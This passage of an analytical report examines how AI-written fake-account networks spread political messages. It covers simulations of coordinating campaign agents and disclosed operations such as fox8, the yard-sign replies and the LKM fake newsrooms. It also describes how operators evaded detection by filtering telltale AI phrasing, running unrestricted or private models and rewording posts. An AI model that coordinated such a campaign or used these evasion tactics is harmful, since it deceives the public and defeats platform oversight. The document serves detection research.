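The experiment suggests that reshares can help an operator reach people with political material, but the extra exposure did not detectably change users' minds. It removed reshares that mostly came from people the users knew, during a national election they were hearing about from many other sources. It did not test whether a crowd of invented neighbours, as in the tram case, could sway opinion on a local question where few residents had a settled view. Many of the reshared posts also linked to news sites, which helps explain the drop in partisan news clicks.

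In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied the whole network by reconstructing the paths of about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Each path forms a tree, with the original post at the root and a new branch for every reshare. A page that broadcasts to a million followers produces a wide, shallow tree, while a rumour that passes from friend to friend produces a long, thin one.

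Most content on Facebook spread through broadcasts, mainly by pages. Misinformation relied more on long chains between individuals, kept going by a small number of very active users, and it moved more slowly but still reached millions of people. González-Bailón and colleagues think misinformation probably spread this way because Facebook aimed its rules mostly at pages and groups, which left a gap in enforcement. When the company moderated aggressively around the election, the spread of misinformation fell dramatically.

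Falsehoods may therefore have spread through resharing between individuals because Facebook policed that route least, rather than because resharing naturally suits them. An operator would have a reason to use the route for as long as Facebook policed it least. Those chains also ran through real people with real friends, whom a network of new accounts would first have to attract.

### Who needs the click

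Someone who earns money from advertisements on a website, a scammer with a fake shop and a government that wants an audience for its own news outlet all need people to visit their sites. They will accept a large loss of reach in order to include a link. If only 5,000 people see a post with a link and 2% of them click, the site gets a hundred visitors, while a post that 100,000 people see brings none if it doesn't tell them where to go.

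The suspicious QAnon network with ties to Vietnam, which copied articles onto its own domains, had this kind of reason to post links. An operator can also leave the link out of the post that attracts attention. The post contains a picture and a provocative sentence, and the link is in the profile, the first comment or a private message. The campaign then spreads through native posts even though its purpose is to send people elsewhere.

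The tram firm has no such need. Its client wants councillors to believe that residents oppose the line, and councillors can come to believe that without leaving the app. Links might still be useful, though. A link to a newspaper article about delays at the building site would make the nurse more credible, and a link to a petition would give real opponents something to sign.

### Synthetic consensus

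The best argument that AI-written networks will work inside platforms is a prediction in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. It describes how a swarm of AI-controlled accounts could create a "synthetic consensus". The accounts would introduce the same narrative into separate communities, adapting it to each, so that people with little else in common appear to agree. They would also like one another's posts to make the narrative seem popular. Real users would then adjust their views to what their peers seem to think, which, according to the article, influences people more than evidence does. Some would pass the message on themselves.

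An operator can do all of this without an outside website, but needs many accounts that seem independent. A language model can supply these cheaply and keep them in character for months.

The article predicts that the accounts will create the impression of agreement by posting and liking, and it mentions sharing mainly as something that persuaded humans do afterwards. If the prediction is right, an AI-written network might not reshare much.

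The published claim is also weaker than the one in the 2025 preprint, which called synthetic consensus the immediate effect of swarms and predicted an illusion of majority agreement "within days". The version in *Science* gives no timeframe and presents the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated messages. It adds that the effects may weaken where platform design reduces those rewards.

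The article's historical example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts. In 2016, only 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes part of this to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes. That explanation is plausible, but labour may not have been the main obstacle. If Twitter mainly showed the posts to a small group, more posts might have reached mostly the same people.

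### Why cheap accounts may not be enough

A network of new accounts can be very active and still have no audience. Forwarding a message among forty Telegram channels without subscribers achieves nothing, and neither does reposting it among X accounts that follow only each other. The *Science* article predicts that agents will infiltrate communities and win real followers before they push a message. Software can wait while it builds this audience, so the lack of one is mostly a problem for networks that need to spread a message quickly.

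The article also suggests that as AI-written posts fill the feeds, platforms and readers may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would hurt the swarm along with ordinary users, because forty unknown residents would count for less than one well-known person. Operators might then do better by persuading or paying the owner of an established account than by opening another two hundred accounts.

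Language models make it cheaper to produce text for fake news sites as well as for fake social media accounts, and nothing in the technology itself favours one over the other. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so the article concludes that they are intended for the programs that collect text for training language models. If so, the operators want chatbots to repeat their claims later, rather than clicks or apparent popularity on a social network.

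### More than two choices

Most of what an operator can do with AI-written accounts involves neither reshares nor links. On X, the tram firm would do best to have each account write original complaints, like the other accounts' posts within two hours and answer anyone who replies. On Telegram it would need forwards, and on TikTok it would need videos that people watch to the end. On any of the four platforms, it could keep a petition link in its profiles. A swindler with the same accounts might post in much the same way and change only where the link leads.

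The second claim, that AI-written networks would amplify their messages as the QAnon pages did, is therefore more plausible if it covers all amplification within a platform, not just resharing. This broader version is also closer to what Kim and Kim measured, because their internal sources included uploaded pictures and videos as well as reshares. An operator who doesn't need clicks has good reason to leave out links on X and Facebook, given how their feeds work in 2026, but passing on other people's messages remains the main way to reach strangers only on Telegram.

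## What AI agents do in simulated campaigns

Several research groups have built artificial social networks of AI agents, and a few have told some of the agents to run a campaign. In these simulations, researchers can record every post an agent saw, every action it took and sometimes the reason it gave. Outsiders studying a real influence operation see only what its accounts posted, not the options its operators rejected.

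These simulations are relevant to the second claim mainly when the agents plan for themselves. If language models with a shared goal reshare and reply without being told to, an operator who doesn't specify a method will get a campaign that stays largely inside the platform.

### Ten agents and a hashtag

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network modelled on X with 50 accounts, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were organic agents, which played ordinary users and had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of the organic agents shared the campaign's views and half opposed them.

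Each run lasted 50 steps. At each step an agent received a feed of up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. It could then post, reshare, like, comment or follow.

The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the goal-only condition, the campaign agents knew their aim but not who else was working towards it. In the known-teammates condition, each agent also knew the names of the other nine. In the joint-planning condition, they also met in a private channel every five steps, where they reviewed how their posts had done and each proposed three tactics. A separate agent merged the proposals into a ranked list of five tactics for the whole group.

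| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Overlap in what agents reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of agents' own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Reshares per campaign post by organic agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
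| Comments per campaign post by organic agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | – |

The overlap figure compares the posts that two agents reshared, from 0 if they had none in common to 1 if they reshared exactly the same ones. The similarity figure compares the meaning of posts, also with a maximum of 1. The campaign agents scored far above the organic agents on both, although the same model wrote the posts for both groups.

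Agents that were only told who their teammates were changed their behaviour about as much as agents that also planned together. One agent that hadn't planned with its teammates explained a reshare by writing, "I want to retweet this because it strongly supports my teammate's message". In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found that a campaign doesn't need central direction. In their simulation of 100 malicious and 900 ordinary agents, groups without a leader got more likes and reposts from ordinary agents than groups in which a leader assigned the tasks.

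### How much of this is chance?

If a campaign agent picked accounts to reshare at random, about 18% of its reshares would go to teammates on average, since nine of the other 49 agents are teammates. The goal-only figure of 82% is about four and a half times as high.

This baseline is rough because agents choose among posts, not accounts. If the campaign agents posted more than the others, they wrote a larger share of the available posts. But posting volume alone would produce 82% only if each campaign agent posted about 20 times as often as each organic agent.

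The feed also raises the baseline, because half of it came from followed accounts and campaign agents followed one another more than chance would predict. In the goal-only condition, about 27% of their follows went to teammates. If all accounts had posted equally often, teammates' posts would have filled at most about 23% of a campaign agent's feed, still far below 82%.

The hashtag probably explains more of the gap. At the start only campaign agents had it, so almost any early post that contained it came from a teammate. An agent searching for posts to reshare to spread the hashtag would keep choosing teammates' posts, even with no information that it had teammates. A detector would treat this as coordination, although it could result simply from ten agents searching for the same word.

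### What the model decided

The goal-only condition is the best evidence that agents begin resharing one another's posts without being told to. Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the agents no explicit coordination guidelines in any condition. But in their appendix they describe the known-teammates prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", and the joint-planning condition used the same prompt. The rise from 82% to 96% may therefore be partly due to agents following instructions.

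According to the appendix, a random number generator with a threshold of 0.5 determined whether an agent posted, reshared, liked, commented or followed, and the model then produced the content. The agents' stated reasons suggest that the model also chose which post to reshare. The random draw is a more serious problem for the second claim, because it largely set how often agents reshared or wrote something new, so the simulation can't show which a model would choose more often.

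The simulation also can't show whether agents prefer reshares to links, because sharing a link was not among the listed actions and Orlando and colleagues did not measure it. The agents' goal favoured staying on the platform too, since sending readers to a website does not help spread a hashtag. Agents told to collect signatures on a petition site would have had a reason to post its address.

The agents had a freer choice in the private planning sessions, where they could propose any tactic they could describe. They settled on boosting posts that had already done well, keeping to one message, talking to receptive users, promoting one another and repeating shared phrases. None of these tactics involves sending anyone to a website, but the agents were planning for a hashtag campaign in which they had no way to use websites.

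The figures on organic agents need similar care. Reshares per campaign post rose by 59% between the goal-only and joint-planning conditions, but the users who reshared them were also run by Llama and were no more varied than before. The campaign agents also found an audience much more easily than the tram firm's new accounts would on X, because half the posts in every feed came from strangers and, with only 50 accounts, each agent could see much of what the others wrote.

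### A campaign in ten phases

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran much larger simulations. Their main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign operators, all running on the model Gemma 4 31B. They also completed one run with ten times as many of each to show that the system could handle it. A manager agent, invisible on the platform, followed the campaign's progress and sent the operators private guidance.

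The campaign had ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and each limited what operators could do. They could not publish campaign material until the fourth phase, content production. In the fifth, laundering, they could relay or cross-reference material already in circulation, and a later amplification phase allowed the full range of public activity. Within these limits, the model chose one action at a time from a list that included posting, commenting, reacting, following and searching. It had more control over its actions than Llama had in the smaller study, although the researchers' phases still determined when it could relay anything.

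Olejnik and colleagues gave each civilian a score from 0 to 10 on an opinion, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and a fixed rule changed the score by

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian and *r* is a weight for repeated exposure. The rate *λ* sets how easily the opinion moves, *d* is the direction the post pushes it and *γ* is the judge's confidence. If any factor is zero, the score does not change.

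Olejnik and colleagues ran each experiment 13 times with operators and 13 times without, on matched populations. They then subtracted the average change without operators from the average change with them. The campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three shifts were statistically clear but small on a ten-point scale, and their size depends on the rule above. Olejnik and colleagues say the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

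The second claim depends more on how the messages travelled, and the results don't settle whether they spread mainly through operators or through civilians. About half the civilians in each experiment had a recorded interaction with an operator. A separate measure, civilian-mediated reach, averaged 9,267 in the campaign on insects and Russia and 9,391 in the campaign on institutions, each with 10,000 civilians, which suggests that civilians played a large role. But the measure of civilian relaying was low, averaging 0.154 in the first campaign, with a standard deviation more than twice the mean, and 0.002 in the second.

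Opinions on insects and Russia moved mostly during content production, when operators first published their own posts. Trust in institutions moved most during amplification, followed by content production. This fits the idea that original posts can have much of the effect that reshares used to have. The support is weak because the phases differed in several ways at once and operators could also write new posts during amplification. The reported results don't include link counts.

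### Agents that could post links

Many simulated networks have no links. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed seven million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a site like X where every user is an AI agent and the model chose its own actions. The actions they list include posting, replying, liking, following and searching the web, but not resharing or sharing links. Other researchers make such choices in advance. In *TeleTwin*, for example, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) built artificial Telegram campaigns to test detectors and decided which ones would drop their links.

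A simulation of ordinary users comes closer to offering a choice between resharing and bringing in outside material. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them backgrounds from an American election survey. Each user could write a post about one of ten news headlines or repost something from its feed. On average over five runs, 52.5% of these actions were reposts and 47.4% were new posts. The share of reposts rose to 58.6% when the researchers hid follower and repost counts, and fell to 49.6% when they hid users' biographies. The agents had no strong preference, and modest interface changes shifted the balance. However, they had no campaign to run, and they responded to headlines rather than posting links.

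*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the technology forum on Voat, the site where many banned QAnon followers regrouped. The agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual content restrictions, and could share links from a catalogue of 1,000 web addresses taken from the real forum. The simulation was run 30 times, for 30 simulated days each. At each turn, the software offered an agent two actions, picked at random from five, and the option of doing nothing. Sharing a link and commenting each had a weight of 6 in the random pick, while writing an original post had a weight of 0.5. Links were common because the researchers weighted them 12 times as heavily as original posts. That was reasonable for imitating a forum built around links, but it means the results can't show what the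 agents would have preferred.

The largest set of links comes from Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents belong to separate human owners. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days and found 971,325 web addresses in them, about one for every eight messages.

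The share of links that led away from Moltbook depends on how one classifies clawhub.ai, which received 48.4% of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues count it as part of the platform's own infrastructure and conclude that over 80% of links pointed there. But clawhub.ai is a separate website, so by the definition used here links to it were external, and at least half of all links led away from Moltbook. Only 10.0% went to moltbook.com itself.

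Much of this linking was probably spam. Four-fifths of the addresses appeared in comments, nearly all of them direct replies to a post, and each distinct address appeared about 17 times on average. Wikipedia received 290 links. The agents also showed little sign of supporting one another, since only 3.3% of the connections between them went both ways. The figure was 56% to 68% in the ten-agent campaign, although ten agents in a small network meet far more often than 120,000 in a large one. Agents don't seem to form mutual support networks merely because they share a platform. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on Moltbook, assumes in its threat model, rather than observes, that attackers comment on and upvote one another's content.

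Moltbook's agents mainly followed instructions. Every half hour they fetched a checklist from the platform's server and worked through it. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it was not a step on the checklist, and 97.3% of comments never received an upvote. If an operator put "reshare a teammate's post" or "add our link" on such a checklist, the agents would probably do it.

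### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies gave agents a campaign goal, a free choice of actions and working links at the same time. An experiment with all three could use the tram dispute. Researchers would simulate a city with several hundred residents, many of them undecided, and tell a group of campaign agents to turn opinion against the line, without mentioning a hashtag or method. At every step, the model would choose whether to post, reply, like or reshare, and whether to include a link. The links would lead to newspaper articles and a petition that residents could open and read. Researchers would randomise the order of the options in case the model favours whichever comes first.

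The same agents would then need a different goal, such as collecting signatures for the petition. If they post few links when the goal is to change opinions and many when it is to collect signatures, they are fitting the method to the task, as a sensible human operator would. A group with no campaign goal would show how often the model posts links without one.

The feed should vary too. In one version, posts with links would reach as many residents as other posts, and in another they would reach far fewer. The second claim would have the strongest support if agents trying to change opinions left links out even when links didn't reduce their reach. If they dropped links only after seeing posts with links do badly, the platform's ranking would be the better explanation, and their behaviour could change when the ranking does. If they kept linking to newspapers to make the nurse more believable,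 that would be evidence against the claim.

The agents should also have accounts on a second simulated platform, since cross-platform detection can use a shared link only if it appears on both. The experiment should use several current models, because Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini are far weaker than what an operator can use in late 2026, and a stronger model might plan quite differently. The experiment would also need many more than three runs per condition to detect modest differences.

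A final version would add one line to the prompt, telling the agents either to reshare or to post links. If they nearly always follow it, as the agents on Moltbook followed their checklist, their default choice will matter only in campaigns whose operators don't give such an instruction.

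## What AI-written networks have done in the wild

Operators have used language models to write for networks of fake accounts since at least 2023. Researchers, platforms and AI companies have exposed enough of these networks to compare them. In most, a person or a simple program decided how the accounts behaved and the model only wrote the text, so the cases mainly show what human operators prefer.

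### fox8 on Twitter

The most detailed figures describe a network that promoted cryptocurrency on Twitter in 2023. ChatGPT used to refuse improper requests with a standard message, and a careless operator's software would post the refusal as a tweet. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Among the rest were accounts that kept linking to three suspicious websites, one of them fox8.news. They identified all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the network fox8.

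Yang and Menczer then collected up to 200 recent tweets from each account. On average, 25.6% were original posts, 36.1% were replies and 38.4% were retweets or, rarely, quotes. They suspect that a single program used fixed probabilities to select each account's next action, while ChatGPT wrote the posts and replies. If so, the operator's settings, rather than ChatGPT, determined how often the accounts posted, replied and reshared.

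The operator apparently wanted people to visit the three sites, which took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. Only about 3% of the average account's tweets linked to the sites, but at roughly 150 tweets per account, that makes about 5,000 links across the network.

Each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network but, in its recent tweets, had replied to only about three of them. An average account would have posted around 50 replies, so most went to outsiders unless it kept answering the same three accounts. The pattern for retweets was similar. By contrast, the ten simulated campaign agents of Orlando and colleagues directed 82% to 96% of their reshares to teammates.

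### Replying to strangers

Some operators have not used reshares at all. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that posed as American conservatives during the 2024 election campaign. The accounts published over 130,000 posts, all replies to real users. They supported Donald Trump, attacked Democratic candidates for the Senate and took sides in two Republican primaries. Many of their replies were about sport, probably as camouflage. The accounts did not respond when users answered them.

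Linvill and Warren of Clemson University compare the replies to campaign signs in American front yards. One sign persuades hardly anyone, but a street full of them makes a candidate look popular.

By mid-September the whole network had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or about one repost for every 53 posts. A typical reply still got several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would add up to 3.9 million views. The accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of whom seemed to be fake, so reposting could hardly have produced that many views.

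The network first used an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Linvill and Warren know this because replies from both models included details about the model that wrote them. Dolphin sometimes added notes about following its instructions, such as the instruction not to repeat anything from the original tweet. It also mentioned kittens, apparently because the operator had copied a prompt by Dolphin's creator that promised the model a $2,000 tip each time it obeyed and threatened to kill a kitten each time it refused.

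A network that supported Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, worked in a similar way that year. Researchers at Clemson found it, and OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) confirms that its operators used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for X, usually with hashtags. According to allAfrica, the accounts flooded discussions with pro-government or irrelevant material, and some accidentally posted their own instructions. Drowning out a discussion takes many posts but no clicks. Most earlier networks of this kind exposed themselves by pasting the same text into many accounts. A researcher explained in Polity (2024) that this one used ChatGPT to write posts that were similar but rarely identical.

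*Green Cicada Network* (2024), a report by the security company CyberCX, describes at least 5,000 accounts on X, most of them dormant, controlled by a system built on a language model. The system reworded real users' posts on divisive subjects and published the results as new posts and replies. It also engaged with real users' posts to amplify them. Malformed outputs helped expose the system. CyberCX linked it to China and thought that it was still experimental and that one person with good home hardware could have built and run it.

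The Green Cicada network could reword a useful complaint instead of resharing it, and post it as though another person had thought of it independently. An older network would have had to retweet the complaint, which leaves a visible connection to the original.

A smaller version appeared in early 2026. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes accounts on X that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos while posting AI-generated political commentary. X suspended the accounts, which numbered 130 according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026).

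### When the model chooses the action

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The service used Claude, Anthropic's model, to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore each post it came across.

The Hacker News (2025) adds that the service ran at least four campaigns and kept a structured record for each invented person to keep the character consistent across platforms. The operators told the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. The posts that Claude assessed came from real users, so the accounts were both talking to strangers and resharing their posts.

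This case is the closest real equivalent to the simulations. Anthropic's summary gives no totals for the four actions, which did not include posting links, so we can't tell whether Claude preferred comments to reshares. Anthropic reports that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but that figure counts the accounts they reacted to, not the people who answered. No post went viral, and the operator was aiming for long-term contact instead.

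### Operations built around websites

A network of fake newspapers is the clearest counterexample to the second claim. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles were new, and others were real journalists' stories rewritten with a political slant that varied by country and apparently by client.

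Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. Within three minutes on 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and accounts on X spread the links. The operators also had Claude put three or four internal links in each article to help the sites rank higher in search engines. AI made the websites easier to produce, and the accounts existed largely to promote them.

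A Turkish company sold an election-manipulation system that combined both approaches. The system was aimed at Malaysia and included about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which published articles that Claude had rewritten. Clients could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

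The International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, also depended on its website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. On Substack, the institute's account also replied to real users, usually asking them to follow it. ChatGPT had not written the articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

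Trolling Stone, a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), was an operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and their fake accounts mostly commented on the operation's own articles on Facebook, YouTube, Medium and news sites. When the accounts attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage, some comments cited an outside article that supposedly refuted the reporting. A member of the operation had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it came out.

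A Kenyan case suggests why one operator might use links for some jobs and not for others. Anthropic found a person who had Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 tweets, with hashtags praising the energy minister. The person used the same template to advertise retail brands, and in one of those promotions every fifth post contained a link. Links bring visitors, which a shop needs and a minister doesn't, so this one case fits the idea that the goal determines the method.

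### One campaign, two announcements

Two widely reported disclosures in 2026 concern what seems to be a single Chinese campaign against American data centres. OpenAI named it Data Center Bandwagon in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operators probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial government clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity bills, then posted them on X with hashtags and links to real news stories. The operators had nothing to gain from traffic to those newspapers, but the links made their invented Americans look well informed.

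It is not entirely clear whether the campaign stayed on one platform. OpenAI writes that the operators' material appeared on several, but all its examples about data centres come from X. It rates the activity as confined to one platform, though the rating comes at the end of a second case, called Tech and Tariffs, and may apply only to that case. The operators had also written a plan for Facebook accounts to amplify messages by interacting with one another while appearing organic, but the plan doesn't show that they carried it out.

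Tech and Tariffs contains some of the clearest resharing in any of these cases. Fake accounts on X reposted a ChatGPT-written post about American intelligence agencies. Accounts from two parts of the network also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The reposting accounts had apparently not published any ChatGPT text themselves. An operator can therefore use a model to write a few posts and have other accounts reshare them without using a model.

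In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reported that 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy. X did not explain what the others were doing.

Darren Linvill of Clemson searched for the posts in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. Using an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, he found 90 posts, all from January, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. They consisted mostly of links. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts about data centres. Zero engagement doesn't strictly prove zero views, and a search for one hashtag could have missed some of the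 200 accounts. But X published nothing that suggests a larger audience.

Linvill also said the posts were clearly connected to the campaign OpenAI had described in June, so the two announcements should count as one case. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them.

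### Who saw the posts

AI companies often rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the activity stayed in one community on one platform, and Category Four means it spread to mainstream media. The LKM sites reached only Category Two, because their articles appeared on several sites and accounts but found little audience beyond them. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions relied on established media, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian talking points every day.

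The best evidence on what determines reach comes from another of OpenAI's February cases, Fish Food. Its operators wrote for Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. They once asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different account. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

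The same model wrote both tweets from the same instructions, so the writing probably doesn't explain the difference. A single batch of tweets can't separate the effect of followers from the effects of other differences between accounts, but it supports the view that getting an audience is harder than producing text.

In a status report that OpenAI saw, a Chinese operator counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Nobody has verified the figures, and some of that engagement may have come from the operation's own accounts. High engagement doesn't always reflect real interest. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a pro-Beijing network in which posts by accounts with virtually no followers received thousands of replies and reposts from other fake accounts.

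*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, has the strongest figures on resharing. The company used machine learning to identify fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. The typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, but each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. In 2026, 72% of these accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% across the whole set. According to Two Six Technologies, these accounts produce much of the material that the rest of the network uses.

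These are a contractor's findings, and the full report is available only on request. The public version doesn't divide the other 90% into reposts, replies and anything else. The company didn't select accounts for AI-written text. It believes operators use AI mainly to make images and translate, and it found that the accounts' output had halved since 2024. It also left out short-lived accounts and those that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, which would exclude most of the accounts Linvill and Warren studied.

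### The networks compared

The table leaves out operations that worked mainly through broadcasters or established news sites.

| Network | What the AI did | Platforms | How it spread messages | Outside sites | What exposed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 (2023) | Wrote posts and replies | Twitter | 26% posts, 36% replies, 38% reshares | Three of its own | Leaked phrase, then links | 74 followers per account |
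| Digital Yard Signs (2024) | Wrote replies | X | Replies only | None known | Researchers; leaks showed the model | One repost per 53 posts |
| Pro-Kagame network (2024) | Wrote comments | X | Comments and hashtags | None known | Researchers, with leaked prompts | Unknown |
| Green Cicada (2024, 2026) | Reworded real posts | X | Posts, replies, boosting others | None known | Malformed output, later matching style | Probably ineffective in 2024 |
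| Influence service (2025) | Wrote comments and chose actions | X, Facebook | Likes, shares, comments | None known | AI developer | Nothing viral |
| LKM sites (2025) | Wrote and rewrote articles | X, websites | Links and comments | About 70 of its own | AI developer | Little |
| Trolling Stone (2025) | Wrote articles and comments | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Medium | Mostly comments on its own articles | Some links | AI developer | Single digits per post |
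| Fish Food (2025) | Wrote posts and comments | X, Telegram | Original posts, some quoting | Some links | AI developer | 57 to 150,000 views |
| Malaysian system (2026) | Built the system, rewrote news | X, YouTube, a website | Reposts, comments, fake views | One of its own | AI developer | No breakout found |
| Kenyan tweets (2026) | Wrote batches of 50 | X | Posts with hashtags | Links in retail promotion | Tip between AI developers | No real audience found |
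| Data Center Bandwagon (2026) | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | X, perhaps others | Posts with hashtags | Links to real news | AI developer, later X | None found |
| Tech and Tariffs (2025–26) | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | X | Posts, reposts, quotes | None known | AI developer | Little or none |
| Burke Institute (2026) | Wrote promotional posts | Five platforms | Posts with links, some replies | One of its own | AI developer | Low views |

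### Which networks investigators find

Investigators found these networks because something gave them away, and that affects what the known cases have in common. In the fox8 study, the first search found 9,112 accounts that had posted the chatbot phrase. All 1,140 members of the network came from that group, and the other 7,972 accounts served as the comparison group. Every member had therefore both posted the phrase and linked to one of the three sites. An account that never linked to them would have been left out of the network, however often it retweeted. So the study can't show how many AI-written networks promote websites.

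To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are 20 networks and ten of them promote a website. If investigators find six of those ten but only two of the others, three-quarters of the known networks will promote a website, compared with half of all networks.

Searching for leaked phrases will tend to find networks that write many posts or replies and miss those that mostly reshare. A model can leak its instructions only in text that it writes, and a plain reshare contains no new text. If 500 accounts reshare one AI-written post, only one text could contain a leak, compared with 500 if each account publishes its own reply.

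AI developers also see only part of these operations. They can see a customer asking for 50 comments, but they usually have no record of resharing, because it doesn't require a language model. They also see nothing when an operator runs an open model on private hardware. Several of these operators had access to such models. The yard-sign network moved to Dolphin, and the Chinese operator's reports mention experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen.

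Style can expose a network too. Jones, in *Nobody Talks Like This*, identified 50 probably AI-written accounts posting about the war in Sudan, partly by their odd idioms, em dashes and repeated slogans. But operators can hide these signs as well. Some of those in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases asked for text without em dashes or other typical signs of AI writing, and Yang and Menczer note that a basic keyword filter would have removed the phrase that exposed fox8.

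A network that promotes no website, filters its output and runs its own model could escape all these methods. Such networks are surely under-represented among the known cases, and nobody knows by how much. The low engagement of known networks may also be misleading, because careless operators are easier to catch and AI companies sometimes stop an operation before it builds an audience. But Two Six Technologies found its accounts in a different way, and most of those also got little attention.

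### Replies, reshares and links

The clearest counts of replies and reshares come from fox8 and the yard-sign network. The yard-sign accounts only replied, while the fox8 accounts reshared slightly more than they replied (38.4% to 36.1%). Two cases are too few to establish a rule. Comments also dominate in the pro-Kagame network and Trolling Stone, but investigators are more likely to find networks that reply, so resharing is probably more common than these cases suggest.

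Replies might still be gaining ground because, unlike a repost, a reply under a popular post can reach that post's readers even if the account has no followers. Replying has also become very cheap, because a language model can read each post and write something relevant, which used to require a person.

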